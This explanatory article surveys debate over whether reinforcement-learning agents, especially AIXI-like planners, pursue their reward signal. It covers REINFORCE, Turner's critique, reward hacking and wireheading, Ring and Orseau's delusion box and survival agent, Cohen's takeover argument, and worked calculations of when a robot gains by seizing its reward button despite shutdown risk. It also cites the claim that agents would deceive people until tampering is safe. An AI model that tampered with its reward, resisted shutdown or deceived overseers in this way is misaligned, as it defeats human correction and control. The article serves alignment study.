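# Do Reinforcement-Learning Agents That Plan Like AIXI Pursue Their Reward Signal?

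## What it means for training, or for an agent, to maximise reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and a single number, the reward, measures how well it is doing. People in the field routinely say that such programs maximise reward. The phrase can describe the training procedure or the aims of the program that training produces, and AI-safety researchers disagree about how often a trained program aims for reward. They disagree most about programs that plan ahead, because AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable theoretical model of an ideal planning agent, by definition chooses its actions to get reward.

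### A robot, a bin and a button

Suppose a robot clears rubbish from a room. A person at a desk in the corner presses a button each time a piece lands in the bin. Each press sends a 1 down a wire to the robot's computer, and the wire carries a 0 at all other times.

The robot is the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each time step, the robot gets an observation (a camera image, the readings from its joints), takes an action (a command to the wheels or the arm) and then receives a reward, the 0 or 1 on the wire. People often use "reward" for both this number and the rule behind it. The reward signal is the number the robot receives, and the reward function is the rule that assigns rewards to situations or actions, in this case "1 for each piece of rubbish that lands in the bin, otherwise 0". The signal matches the function as long as the person pays attention and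 the wire stays intact.

In the mathematical theory, whatever computes the reward is by convention part of the environment, not the agent. The computation defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. In the room, however, the robot's arm can reach the button on the desk.

The return is the total reward from now on. Most formulations discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

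G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a can that lands in the bin on the next step adds 1 to the return, and a can that lands on the tenth step adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. A quick robot therefore earns a higher return than a slow one that bins just as many cans.

A policy maps what the robot has observed to what it does, usually by assigning probabilities to actions. For example, with a can in front of the camera, the robot might grasp with probability 0.2 and drive on with probability 0.8. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and its parameters are the network's connection weights. A value function estimates the expected return from a situation. A robot holding a can over the bin has received no reward for it yet, but the value of its situation is already high.

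### Three claims in one phrase

"Reinforcement learning maximises reward" can mean that training adjusts the policy towards more reward, that the trained policy scores highly, or that the agent picks its actions because it predicts they will bring reward. The first does not guarantee the second, nor the second the third, though it is easy to start from the first and end up asserting the third.

Training can work as designed, adjusting the robot by reward, and still leave it with a poor score. If the untrained robot drives in circles and never drops anything in the bin, the person never presses the button, and the robot has no reward to learn from. In a milder failure, the robot collects the cans in the open but ignores those under the sofa, because every small change to its habits makes its results slightly worse.

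An agent can score highly without predicting reward. For example, the trained network might implement only four reflexes: drive towards a can in view, grasp a can in reach, carry a can in the gripper to the bin, and let go above it. The robot would earn all the available reward, though none of these reflexes refers to the button, the wire or the person.

An agent can also pursue reward without getting any. A robot that falsely believes the person presses the reward button whenever it spins will spin all day for the sake of reward, and get none.

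*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, an online essay, states that running a policy produced by current reinforcement learning does not necessarily give a system that acts to maximise the reward function. This allows for policies that do act that way, and the robot example does not support a stronger claim.

### What reward does in REINFORCE

The cleanest place to see the claim about training at work is REINFORCE, the rule that Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave for adjusting a network that acts partly at random. In present-day notation, after the robot has observed o, taken action a and gone on to collect return G, the rule changes the weights θ by

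Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(a | o)

Here π(a | o) is the probability that the policy gave to action a after observation o, and moving the weights along the gradient ∇ log π(a | o) makes that action more likely after that observation. The step size α is a small positive constant. The return scales the change in the weights, and a negative return reverses its direction.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a single weight w sets the probability of grasping a can through the logistic function, and w = −1.39, which gives a probability of 0.20. The robot grasps the can and puts it in the bin, for a return of 1. The gradient is 1 minus the probability, or 0.8. With α = 0.5, the weight rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, which raises the probability of grasping next time to about 0.27. If the robot had dropped the can and received no reward, the weight would not have changed.

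Williams also subtracts a baseline from the reward, typically a running average of past rewards, so that a worse result than usual makes the action less likely. REINFORCE stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility", where the characteristic eligibility is the gradient term.

So reward is a multiplier on the policy's update, applied after the robot has acted. The policy doesn't receive reward as an input unless the designers include it in the observations. If they don't, they could cut the reward wire after training and the robot would go on binning cans exactly as before.

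The rule's guarantee is also about training. Williams proved that the average update never points against the gradient of expected reward, and that it points straight along the gradient if all weights share one fixed step size. He describes the objective as a search through all possible weight settings for the one with the highest expected reward, and the training procedure does this searching. The proof holds whatever the weights come to compute, whether that is a set of reflexes, a map of the room or a forecast of the person's button presses, so it gives no reason to expect or rule out the forecast.

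### What reward does in a planner

REINFORCE is model-free, meaning it adjusts behaviour using rewards the agent has experienced, without predicting the environment. A model-based planner has a model that predicts what will follow an action in a given situation, including the reward. Before each move, the planner uses the model to simulate several courses of action, adds up the predicted discounted rewards for each, and takes the first action of the one with the highest total. It then observes the environment again and repeats the calculation.

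If the robot has such a planner, and a model that covers the desk in the corner, it can compare two courses of action. One is to bin a can every six steps. With γ = 0.9, the predicted return is 0.9⁵ + 0.9¹¹ + …, or about 1.3. The other is to roll over to the desk, which takes one step, and hold the button down with the arm, for a reward of 1 on every step after that. The predicted return is then 0.9 + 0.9² + …, or 9. The planner chooses the button, even if the robot has never touched it before. REINFORCE does not build this comparison into the robot. If training has produced only reflexes, the robot will make a habit of pressing the button only if pressing it, or doing something the network treats as similar, led to reward during training. If the network has instead learned to forecast the results of button presses and act on the forecast, the robot could choose an untried button, as the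 planner does.

The planner chooses each action because of the reward it predicts. AIXI is a planner of this type with an idealised model. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, also plans, by growing a tree of simulated moves, but it combines this search with learned networks. The result above depends on the robot's model including the button. If the model contained only cans, floor and bin, pressing the button would never be among the robot's options.

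Some agents fit neither description neatly. A model-free agent can learn to estimate the future reward from each action and always take the action with the highest estimate. Predicted reward therefore guides its decisions, even though it has no model for working out what an action will lead to. Its estimate for pressing the button stays at its initial value until it presses the button, except for what it generalises from similar actions.

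### Turner's test

Finding out whether an agent pursues reward requires separating reward from the task. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets lots of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. An agent with this preference is reward-seeking. In Turner's example, it would rather get the reward for eating pizza without eating it than eat the pizza without getting the reward.

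Suppose the robot is in a corridor with a room at each end, and it has seen both rooms. The left-hand room has an unattended button, wired to the robot, and no rubbish. The right-hand room has cans and a bin, but the person has gone home and nobody will press anything. The robot with four reflexes goes right because the cans are there, whereas the planner with the button in its model always goes left.

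The definition is about choices, and Turner says explicitly that an agent can meet it without representing reward internally. It therefore covers more than agents that act because they predict reward. Suppose the robot bumped the button by accident early in training, and REINFORCE strengthened the movement until it became a habit. This robot also goes left, but without predicting anything. Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, uses "motivation" in a similarly behavioural way: a reward-seeking motivation favours actions believed to lead to high reward, but this is a model of the system's inputs and outputs that doesn't assume a belief-like mechanism inside.

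An agent that tries to take control of its reward button isn't necessarily seeking reward, either. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI might well want control of the button so that nobody could use it to change its values. Such an AI would be seeking power rather than reward, and would guard the button without pressing it.

Ordinary training almost never poses the corridor choice. The person presses when the can lands, so the reward comes when the task is done, and a robot that cares about reward looks the same as one that cares about the task. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, the Redwood post with the definition of motivation, applies this to the rival predictions about powerful AI. An AI that pursues reward, one with a patchwork of context-dependent habits and one with a nearly arbitrary long-term goal can all behave in the way that reinforcement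 learning favours. The follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. Even a high training score is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent would pass Turner's test.

### Reward hacking, reward tampering and wireheading

An agent can also collect reward in ways its designers dislike, and the words for this are easy to confuse.

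Reward hacking is getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. If the person presses the button every time something lands in the bin, the robot can keep tipping the bin over and throwing the same can back in. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) defines hackability formally for a pair of rewards: the proxy, which is used in training, and the true reward, which captures what the designers want. The pair is hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. For example, a robot that keeps rethrowing one can scores higher on number of landings than a robot that clears the room once, but lower on tidiness. The definition does not depend on the agent's reasons, so a robot acting purely on reflex can hack a reward if a can bounced out of the bin early in training and training strengthened what the robot did next.

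Reward tampering is interfering with the process that computes or delivers the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) separates the intended reward, which encourages the task, from the observed reward, which reaches the agent, and examines how an agent could make the two differ. The agent could alter the reward function itself, as when the robot reprograms the button to send a 10 instead of a 1. It could also corrupt the information the function uses. If the person watches the bin through a camera, for example, the robot could tape a photograph of falling cans over the lens. The paper excludes mere gaming of a reward function, so the can-recycler is not tampering, because the button, the wire and the person's eyes all still work as they should.

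Wireheading is taking direct control of one's own reward signal, as when the robot holds down the button. It is a form of tampering, though some writers use "wireheading" for tampering in general. The classic example, which Everitt and colleagues retell, is a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats quickly became addicted to pressing a button that switched on the current, and forgot to eat and sleep.

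Everitt and colleagues also warn that reinforcement-learning agents will often have an instrumental goal to tamper, meaning that they can tamper and that doing so would raise their observed reward. But they define a reinforcement-learning agent as any agent that optimises a cumulative reward signal. The warning applies to the planner in the room with the button. The robot with four reflexes is also a product of reinforcement learning in the everyday sense, but whether the warning applies to it depends on whether training gave it reward as an aim. Everitt and colleagues assume this aim by definition.

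One view holds that agents that plan ahead choose their actions to maximise the reward signal, as AIXI does by definition, and that the better real systems plan, the closer they come to doing this. Turner instead holds that reward shapes the computations inside an agent during training and does not generally become what the agent pursues.

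## The view that AIXI-like planners pursue the reward signal

The case for reward pursuit begins with AIXI because its decision rule fits on a line or two and clearly makes reward the agent's goal. Once AIXI has learned how reward reaches it, it can work out that controlling the delivery would yield more reward than doing the task, and its decision rule then leads it to seek that control. Holders of this view expect real planners to reach the same conclusion if they get good enough.

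In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that a simple agent may merely associate high reward with doing what people want, but a smarter one with a strong understanding of the world may realise that it can also get high reward by tampering with the reward signal. They call tampering "a uniquely rational solution" for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously. On their account, an agent that behaves well while it is weak could start tampering as it improves.

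### AIXI's rule

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, as a formal solution to the problem of "unknown goal and environment". The designer of a general agent cannot list in advance the situations it will meet or the tasks people will set it. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) credits the ingredients to earlier thinkers. Bellman showed how to choose actions when the agent knows the probabilities of their outcomes. When it doesn't know them, it can average over hypotheses, as Bayesians do. Epicurus advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and Ockham preferring simple ones. Solomonoff turned the preference for simplicity into a formula.

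At step t, AIXI takes the action

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] · W

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

Here a is an action, o an observation, r a reward, and m the agent's last time step. "Arg max" gives the action that maximizes the expression to its right.

W is the weight AIXI gives to one complete history of actions, observations and rewards. U is a universal computer, which can run any program. Each program q takes in actions and outputs observations and rewards, so it is a complete hypothesis about the environment. A program counts towards W only if, given the actions in the history, it outputs exactly the observations and rewards in the history. The steps before t have already happened, so a program that gets any of them wrong is permanently excluded, and this is the only way AIXI learns.

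AIXI gives less weight to longer programs among those that remain. ℓ(q) is a program's length in bits, and each extra bit halves its weight. If a 100-bit program and a 103-bit program both fit the past, the shorter one gets eight times the weight. Dividing each weight by the total for all programs that fit the past would turn the weights into probabilities, but AIXI can skip this step because the divisor is the same for every action.

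The bracket adds up the rewards from the current step to the last. Hutter's formula fixes the last step at m and counts all the rewards equally. Other versions discount later rewards, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that the theory does not single out one way of discounting for tasks without a fixed end.

AIXI plans by alternating maxima and sums. It assumes it will choose the best action at each future step (a maximum), and it averages over the environment's possible responses by weight because it can't choose them (a sum). Alternating the two allows later actions to depend on what the agent has seen by then. For example, suppose a can is equally likely to lie to the left or the right of the sofa, and the rubbish robot has time to search only one side. If it picks a side blindly, its expected reward is 0.5. If it can look first, it will always pick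 the right side, and its expected reward is 1. An agent with AIXI's rule therefore looks first, even though nobody programmed it specifically to explore. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI explores as far as it expects exploring to raise its later reward, and stops once it is certain enough.

No agent gets more expected reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments, weighted this way, but that doesn't make AIXI good at any particular job from the start. Bill Hibbard remarks in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that you would not want to ride in a car that AIXI was driving, since other systems start out with a good deal of knowledge about our world. No computer can carry out the sum over programs, so AIXI remains a mathematical definition.

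### Reward as an input

AIXI's formula contains rewards but no description of a task. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) splits the agent's input in each cycle into an ordinary part and a reward, and gives the agent the goal of maximising the rewards it receives. His practical reason is that people will eventually be the environment the agent communicates with, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong", which people do by sending numerical rewards.

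For the rubbish robot, o is the camera image and r is the 0 or 1 on the wire. Cans and bins can appear inside the programs q, but AIXI uses the programs only to predict the next o and r. Suppose two programs fit everything so far, one in which a 1 arrives whenever a can lands in the bin and another in which a 1 arrives whenever anything presses the button. If the button program is right, the bracket adds up the 1s from a held-down button exactly as it would add 1s for cans, and no other term penalizes them.

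Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, describe the reward signal as giving partial information about the task, and AIXI as treating all computable reward functions as hypotheses. A function that gives reward for pressing the button is as admissible as one that gives reward for cans. Each function affects AIXI's choice only through the rewards it predicts, so AIXI is not trying to find out what people want and then do it.

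Experience does not give AIXI a new goal either. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a reinforcement learner's final goal stays fixed on future reward, while the learner revises its estimate of which situations lead there. A robot of this kind values a can in its gripper as a means to reward, and drops the can when it finds a better means. Shane Legg and Hutter write in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that the agent's goal is "in a sense" fixed, since it is to get as much reward as possible. They wanted agents that could take on more than one goal, and people can give such an agent a new task by changing what they reward.

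Bostrom's claim holds for AIXI because the reward term in its formula never changes. The claim applies to a trained network only if future reward was already the network's goal, which Turner disputes.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave AIXI-like agents a device for rewriting their own inputs and worked out which of them would use it. The device, called the delusion box, sits between the agent and the rest of the world, which they call the inner environment. Each action has two parts, a command to the inner environment and a program for the box. The box runs the program on each observation from the inner environment and passes the result to the agent. Initially the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't know at the start that part of its action programs a box, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough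 to give the box as high a probability as their argument needs.

They compare four agents. All of them plan as AIXI does, with alternating maxima and expectations, but they add up different things.

The reinforcement learner, of which AIXI is a special case, adds up rewards between 0 and 1. Since reward is part of its observation, it programs the box to replace every reward with a 1. Ring and Orseau also calculate how sure the agent must be that the box exists. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Programming the box brings an average reward of at least P × 1 per step. Leaving it alone brings at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, generously assuming that the agent would get full reward in any world without a box. So the agent will use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and might use it at a lower P. If r̄ is 0.5, this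 threshold is two-thirds.

The goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations show that it has reached some goal, and each step of delay halves the value. It uses the box if faking those observations is quicker than actually reaching the goal. If faking takes three steps and reaching the goal takes ten, the agent uses the box as long as the fake has more than a 2^(3−10) chance of working, or about 0.8%.

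The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each input it predicts correctly. Once it believes a box exists, it programs the box to produce a predictable sequence.

The knowledge-seeking agent gets utility for ruling out hypotheses about its environment. Only this agent has no lasting use for the box, because it can't learn about the inner environment from the output of its own program. Ring and Orseau argue this for an optimal version that plans with full knowledge of its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

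The goal-seeking agent shows that an agent without a reward signal can still cheat if its goal refers only to what it observes. But the goal-seeking agent loses more by cheating than the reinforcement learner does. Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement learner to a drug user, except that it keeps its ability to reason and take in information. The reinforcement learner can overwrite the reward and leave the camera image alone, but the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they can no longer see their environment.

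Ring and Orseau then made the agents mortal by putting each agent's code in the environment, which can read and overwrite it. They compared these agents with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 on every step that its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. In the simplest case, the only possible replacement for the reinforcement learner's code is a "simpleton" program, which always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. An optimal reinforcement learner sets the box to 1, so it gets a reward of 1 on every step that its code is intact and 0 after a replacement. Its rewards therefore equal the survival agent's utilities. Since both agents also look equally far ahead, they make the same choices, and the learner does what best protects its code, whatever task its designers had in mind.

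The equivalence is exact only in this special case, and only for a learner that knows its environment. Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, and consider it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would behave similarly. The result also requires the box to solve the agent's problem completely. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive, but keeping its code intact does not guarantee it new knowledge, so it still has reasons to interact with the world.

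AIXI itself could not reason in this way about its own code. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that AIXI theory treats the agent as separate from its environment, and propose a version in which agents also predict their own actions. AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so no environment it considers contains AIXI. It could learn that rewards stop after certain events, but could not represent such an event as the end of its own calculation. This weakens the survival result as a claim about AIXI. It does not affect the first experiment with the box, because that experiment changes only the agent's inputs, which computable programs can describe.

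### The magic box

Ring and Orseau assume an agent that already considers the delusion box likely. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent could form this belief from ordinary experience of reward, even if the reward had always measured exactly what people want. Michael Cohen explains the argument step by step in an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

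He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be, from 0 to 1. The number is always right, so what follows can't be due to a badly chosen measure. A camera points at the display, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward.

Two hypotheses explain the agent's past rewards. Under the display hypothesis, which Cohen calls the distal model, reward equals the number on the box, and the agent raises it by improving the world. Under the camera hypothesis, which Cohen calls the proximal model, reward equals the number the camera records. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have been equal on every step, so no past observation favours either hypothesis.

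The agent can separate the two hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera. If the box displays 0.6 and the paper reads 0.9, the display hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera hypothesis predicts 0.9. The agent will always receive 0.9, because its program takes whatever comes from the camera as reward. In Cohen and colleagues' terms, the agent can never refute the idea that the sending of the reward itself satisfied people.

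Six assumptions lead from this set-up to an agent that takes control of its reward:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must use its first few attempts to guess what each game rewards and test the guesses.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. If it cared only about the next five rewards and thought one hypothesis a billion times likelier than the other, it would not bother with a test. With a longer future and two plausible hypotheses, it would.
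3. The display hypothesis does not start out far more plausible than the camera hypothesis. Cohen says that this depends on the setting and fails for a chess-playing agent. "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a hypothesis with a planet, a computer and people who could be influenced through pawn moves. But an agent that works in the wider world has to model cameras and computers anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little.
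4. Experiments are cheap. Cohen considers this very likely for a clever agent with many possible actions.
5. The agent's range of actions is rich enough for some plan to secure its reward against interference. Cohen thinks that this would mean taking over the world, because people would switch off an agent that did anything less.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents in any contest it is possible to win.

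If the assumptions about forming hypotheses, planning, plausibility and experiments that sacrifice little reward hold, the agent runs the test and adopts the camera hypothesis. Whether it can then gain and keep control depends on its available actions and on how it compares with its opponents. Cohen concludes that if it can, it would outcompete people for resources such as energy, according to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*.

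### When trying the button pays

How much reward an agent risks by experimenting depends on what happens if the experiment fails. Suppose the rubbish robot earns an average of 0.5 per step by doing its assigned work, and would receive 1 per step if it controlled its reward button. The discount factor is 0.99. An attempt to gain control takes one step, during which the robot earns nothing, and the outcome is permanent whether the attempt succeeds or fails.

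Honest work for ever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. Control for ever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, but it starts one step later, so a successful attempt is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99. If a failed attempt has no further consequences, the robot goes back to work, which is worth 0.99 × 50 = 49.5. With a probability of success p, the attempt is worth

99p + 49.5(1 − p) = 49.5 + 49.5p

This is more than 50 when p is greater than 0.5 / 49.5, or about 1%. If people instead shut the robot down permanently after a failed attempt, failure is worth nothing. The attempt is then worthwhile only if 99p is greater than 50, so p has to be above about 50.5%.

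The thresholds vary with the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Threshold if failure is harmless | Threshold if failure means shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never worth trying | never worth trying |
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 55.6% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

A very short-sighted robot leaves the button alone because it discounts the future so heavily that losing one step of reward outweighs any later gain. Cohen accepts that the assumption that experiments sacrifice little reward fails for such agents. As the robot becomes more patient, the chance of success it needs before making a harmless attempt falls towards zero, but if failure means shutdown, the chance it needs stays above 50%. That 50% reflects the 0.5 reward per step the robot earns honestly. If it earned 0.9, it would need about a 91% chance of success to risk shutdown. The threshold also depends on how likely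 people are to carry out the threat. With an honest reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, it drops to about 10% if they shut the robot down after only one failed attempt in ten.

For AIXI, p depends on the lengths of programs. Suppose only two programs fit the past. In the first, only cans bring reward, and in the second, any press of the button does. If the second is k bits longer, its probability is 1 / (1 + 2^k). At a discount factor of 0.99, a harmless attempt is worthwhile if k is six, which gives a probability of about 1.5%, but not if k is seven, which gives about 0.8%. The chess player's alternative hypothesis, which includes a planet and its people, would take far more than seven extra bits.

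The calculation assumes that the planner must make the attempt now or not at all, but a real planner could wait for better odds. A robot that faces shutdown and estimates a 30% chance of success keeps collecting cans, and nothing in its behaviour shows that it would try the button at 51%.

Control is also worth more if it lasts. If people have a 1% chance at each step of cutting the robot off permanently, control is worth about 50 instead of 100, so removing that risk is worth about as much to the robot as a whole future of honest work. This is the incentive behind Ring and Orseau's survival result. Bengio and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the mere possibility of tampering later gives an agent strong reasons to preserve itself and to deceive people until it can tamper safely.

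### What critics deny, and Cohen's replies

This view assumes an agent that thinks about where its reward comes from and plans to get more of it. Critics such as Turner doubt that training generally produces such an agent. Cohen's interviewer explains the objection with dogs. A dog that gets treats for tricks may come to want treats. If a breeder instead breeds from the best performer in each litter, the dogs get better at tricks over generations without ever learning that anyone was selecting them. If reinforcement learning is more like breeding, the resulting agent need not have any hypotheses about reward.

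Cohen replies that it helps to drop the word "reward". An agent that keeps meeting new tasks has to treat some of its observations as evidence about what to aim for, just as someone playing a new video game watches the score. The agent can interfere with the physical process that delivers those observations. Cohen also doubts that an agent could collect far more reward than any person could unless it was trying to.

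This reply works best for agents that have to discover their goal. The robot with four reflexes doesn't have to, because its task never changes, and Cohen grants that a policy can do well at some narrow tasks without working out what its goal should be. A network trained with a rule like REINFORCE also may not observe its reward. Cohen expects agents that can't see any reward once they are in use to have limited value in some settings. That is a forecast about which agents people will want to build, and it doesn't establish what training does to agents that can't see a reward.

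Some of the disagreement is about wording. A critic would say that a chess program just wants to win, while Cohen would say that it believes reward comes from winning, and he considers the two descriptions equivalent. Such a program would not count as reward-seeking on Turner's test, since it would not give up a win to get reward in some other way. Cohen's argument therefore allows for planners that never tamper with their reward, but he thinks they need an enormous built-in bias towards the task, and he doesn't expect general-purpose agents to have one unless someone arranges it.

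The interviewer suggests creating the bias in training, by holding paper in front of the camera a few times and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answers that telling the agent this also requires a signal, perhaps from another button. The camera hypothesis then becomes "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone is pressing the other button", which is only a little more complex. He thinks enough such complications might make an agent ignore the hypothesis altogether, and would like people to investigate whether the approach is reasonable.

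Cohen does not think rational planning is inevitable either. He has designed an agent that violates this assumption, but he expects normal progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

Human evolution looks like a counterexample to the argument. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people aim to do so. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and unfinished, and that future learning algorithms will discard policies that neglect reward much more quickly. They will also be able to train on imagined situations. Evolution has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas an algorithm with a model of the world could simulate sperm banks and adjust the policy before it encountered one. But this method would favour reward-seeking policies only if the simulations included successful tampering. For example, a robot trained in simulated rooms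 with cans and a bin but no button would earn no extra reward there by being interested in buttons.

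## The view that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks, will not produce agents that "intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". He expects generally intelligent agents to care about reward somewhat, as many people do, but not as their main aim. When Turner wrote his PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning, he believed that trained agents try to maximise reward, an assumption that Quintin Pope challenged in many conversations with him.

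### Thoughts about pizza and thoughts about reward

Turner starts with the example of someone who eats pizza with friends and, along the way, thinks "the pizza shop is nearby" and "if the slice is near my mouth, take a bite". The taste releases reward in the brain. Credit assignment, the part of learning that works out which thoughts and decisions led to a reward, then makes those thoughts more likely in similar situations. Because the thoughts are about shops and pizza, the person gets better at obtaining pizza. If the person were instead thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", the same process would strengthen that thought, and they would gradually act more for the sake of reward.

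Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people because it suggests something pleasant that any agent would want. He proposes "cognition-updater" instead. While the rubbish robot bins a can, its network is probably computing things about cans, the gripper and the bin, and the button press strengthens those computations. If the robot later learns that presses change its network, it will know that pressing the button itself would make it do so more often. Turner asks why it would want that, since nothing in its training has strengthened thoughts about getting updates.

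A robot's untrained network might happen to compute "if binning this can leads to reward, grasp it", and the reward would then strengthen that rule. Turner replies that if the room is blue, the network might just as well compute "if binning this can leads to a blue wall, grasp it", and nobody expects it to end up caring about blue walls. But the wall is blue whether or not the can lands in the bin, so predicting its colour can't help the robot choose between actions the way predicting reward can.

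In the original post, Turner made the stronger claim that agents that don't think about reward before getting it will not become reward optimizers, because credit assignment would have no such thoughts to strengthen. He has since removed that sentence. In November 2022 he also retracted the more general claim that reward always strengthens whatever computation came before it. A REINFORCE update changes every weight that affects the action's probability, so it can build new computations as well as strengthen old ones. In the revised post, he accepts that training could connect a prediction of reward to a motor routine and so create a new motive. Turner now says that this is only one of many directions training could take, and that the most direct way for an agent to become a reward optimizer is to already be acting for reward.

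### How often training finds the button

A model-free learner gets no direct reinforcement for an action it never takes. Suppose the robot's policy has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button in each episode, where an episode is one attempt at clearing the room. The chance of at least one press in 10,000 episodes is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01, or 1%

In the other 99% of training runs, no update can favour pressing. Even if the robot does press once, that is not enough to form a habit. With a step size of 0.5 and a return of 1, as in the earlier REINFORCE example, one press raises the probability of pressing from 1 in a million to about 1.6 in a million.

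The result depends heavily on these numbers. In a run of a million episodes, the chance of at least one press is 63%, and in ten million it is nearly 100%. Holding the button down also brings a return much higher than 1. A return of 9 would raise the probability about ninetyfold, and a return of 99, which a patient robot could expect, would make pressing almost certain after one update. Many training set-ups cap the size of updates, which would prevent such a jump. To avoid an accidental early press, Turner proposes keeping the button away from the AI until it can predict what pressing would do, so his conclusion here relies on the designers taking this precaution.

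Some people cite proofs that reinforcement learning finds the policy that earns the most reward. Turner discusses value iteration, which keeps a table of the value of every situation and repeatedly updates each value from those of neighbouring situations. A large reward anywhere gradually raises the value of every situation that leads to it. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward of 100 on the twentieth step adds about 13.5 to the value of the starting point. If taking cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, the agent would have to travel there.

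Value iteration needs a complete description of the environment. The corresponding proofs for agents that learn from experience generally assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, which no real agent does. Turner points out that an AI that tried everything would soon kill itself, and Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, gives the example of dropping an anvil on your own head. Turner is right that the proofs don't show that real agents will maximise reward. But his point about exploration doesn't apply to a planner whose model already predicts what pressing the button does, because that planner doesn't need to try it first.

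### Why a robot that likes clean floors might avoid the button

Suppose training has given the robot the goal of clean floors, and the robot is clever enough to understand the button. It predicts that pressing would train it to press again, and that a button-pressing robot would clear away less rubbish. That would be bad for its current goal, so it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks the same reasoning applies to most goals, so he expects an agent to settle on something that accompanied reward in the past before it could come to want reward itself. He also thinks this is why people usually don't wirehead. They come to care about things like dogs, and they would lose that by wireheading.

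In the discussion below the post, he describes an agent that has always received a reward of 1 for raspberries and can now get 100 for a blueberry at the end of a maze. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries instead of raspberries, it can stay out of the maze. The blueberry then never enters its training data, so no update pushes the agent towards blueberries.

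Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to predict the effects of its own training could also predict the reward of 100, and that any sensible model-based agent would pursue it. This is true of a planner that adds up predicted reward, but an agent that only wants raspberries has no reason to act on the prediction. Turner compared the blueberry to a vice. People noticed that vices are habit-forming long before they knew about reward circuits in the brain, and some avoid them for that reason. He was not sure how often an agent would avoid the blueberry in the same way.

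His argument also requires that, before training makes the agent want reward, the agent already has a stable goal other than reward, understands its own training, and controls what it tries. Daniel Filan, another commenter, doubted that the caution would last, since training in a complicated environment should also reward trying new things in case they turn out to be good.

### Selection for high reward

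Another argument for reward-seeking makes no assumptions about an agent's thoughts. Training selects policies that get high reward, and a policy that aims for reward should get a lot of it, so training should produce policies that aim for reward.

Turner first answers with the example of human evolution, which shows that selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues it. One counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee, but it provides little evidence about how likely reward-seeking is. Cohen's reply addresses that likelihood by arguing that evolution is slow and unfinished. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, also disputed the example itself in a comment on the post. He thinks people have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it.

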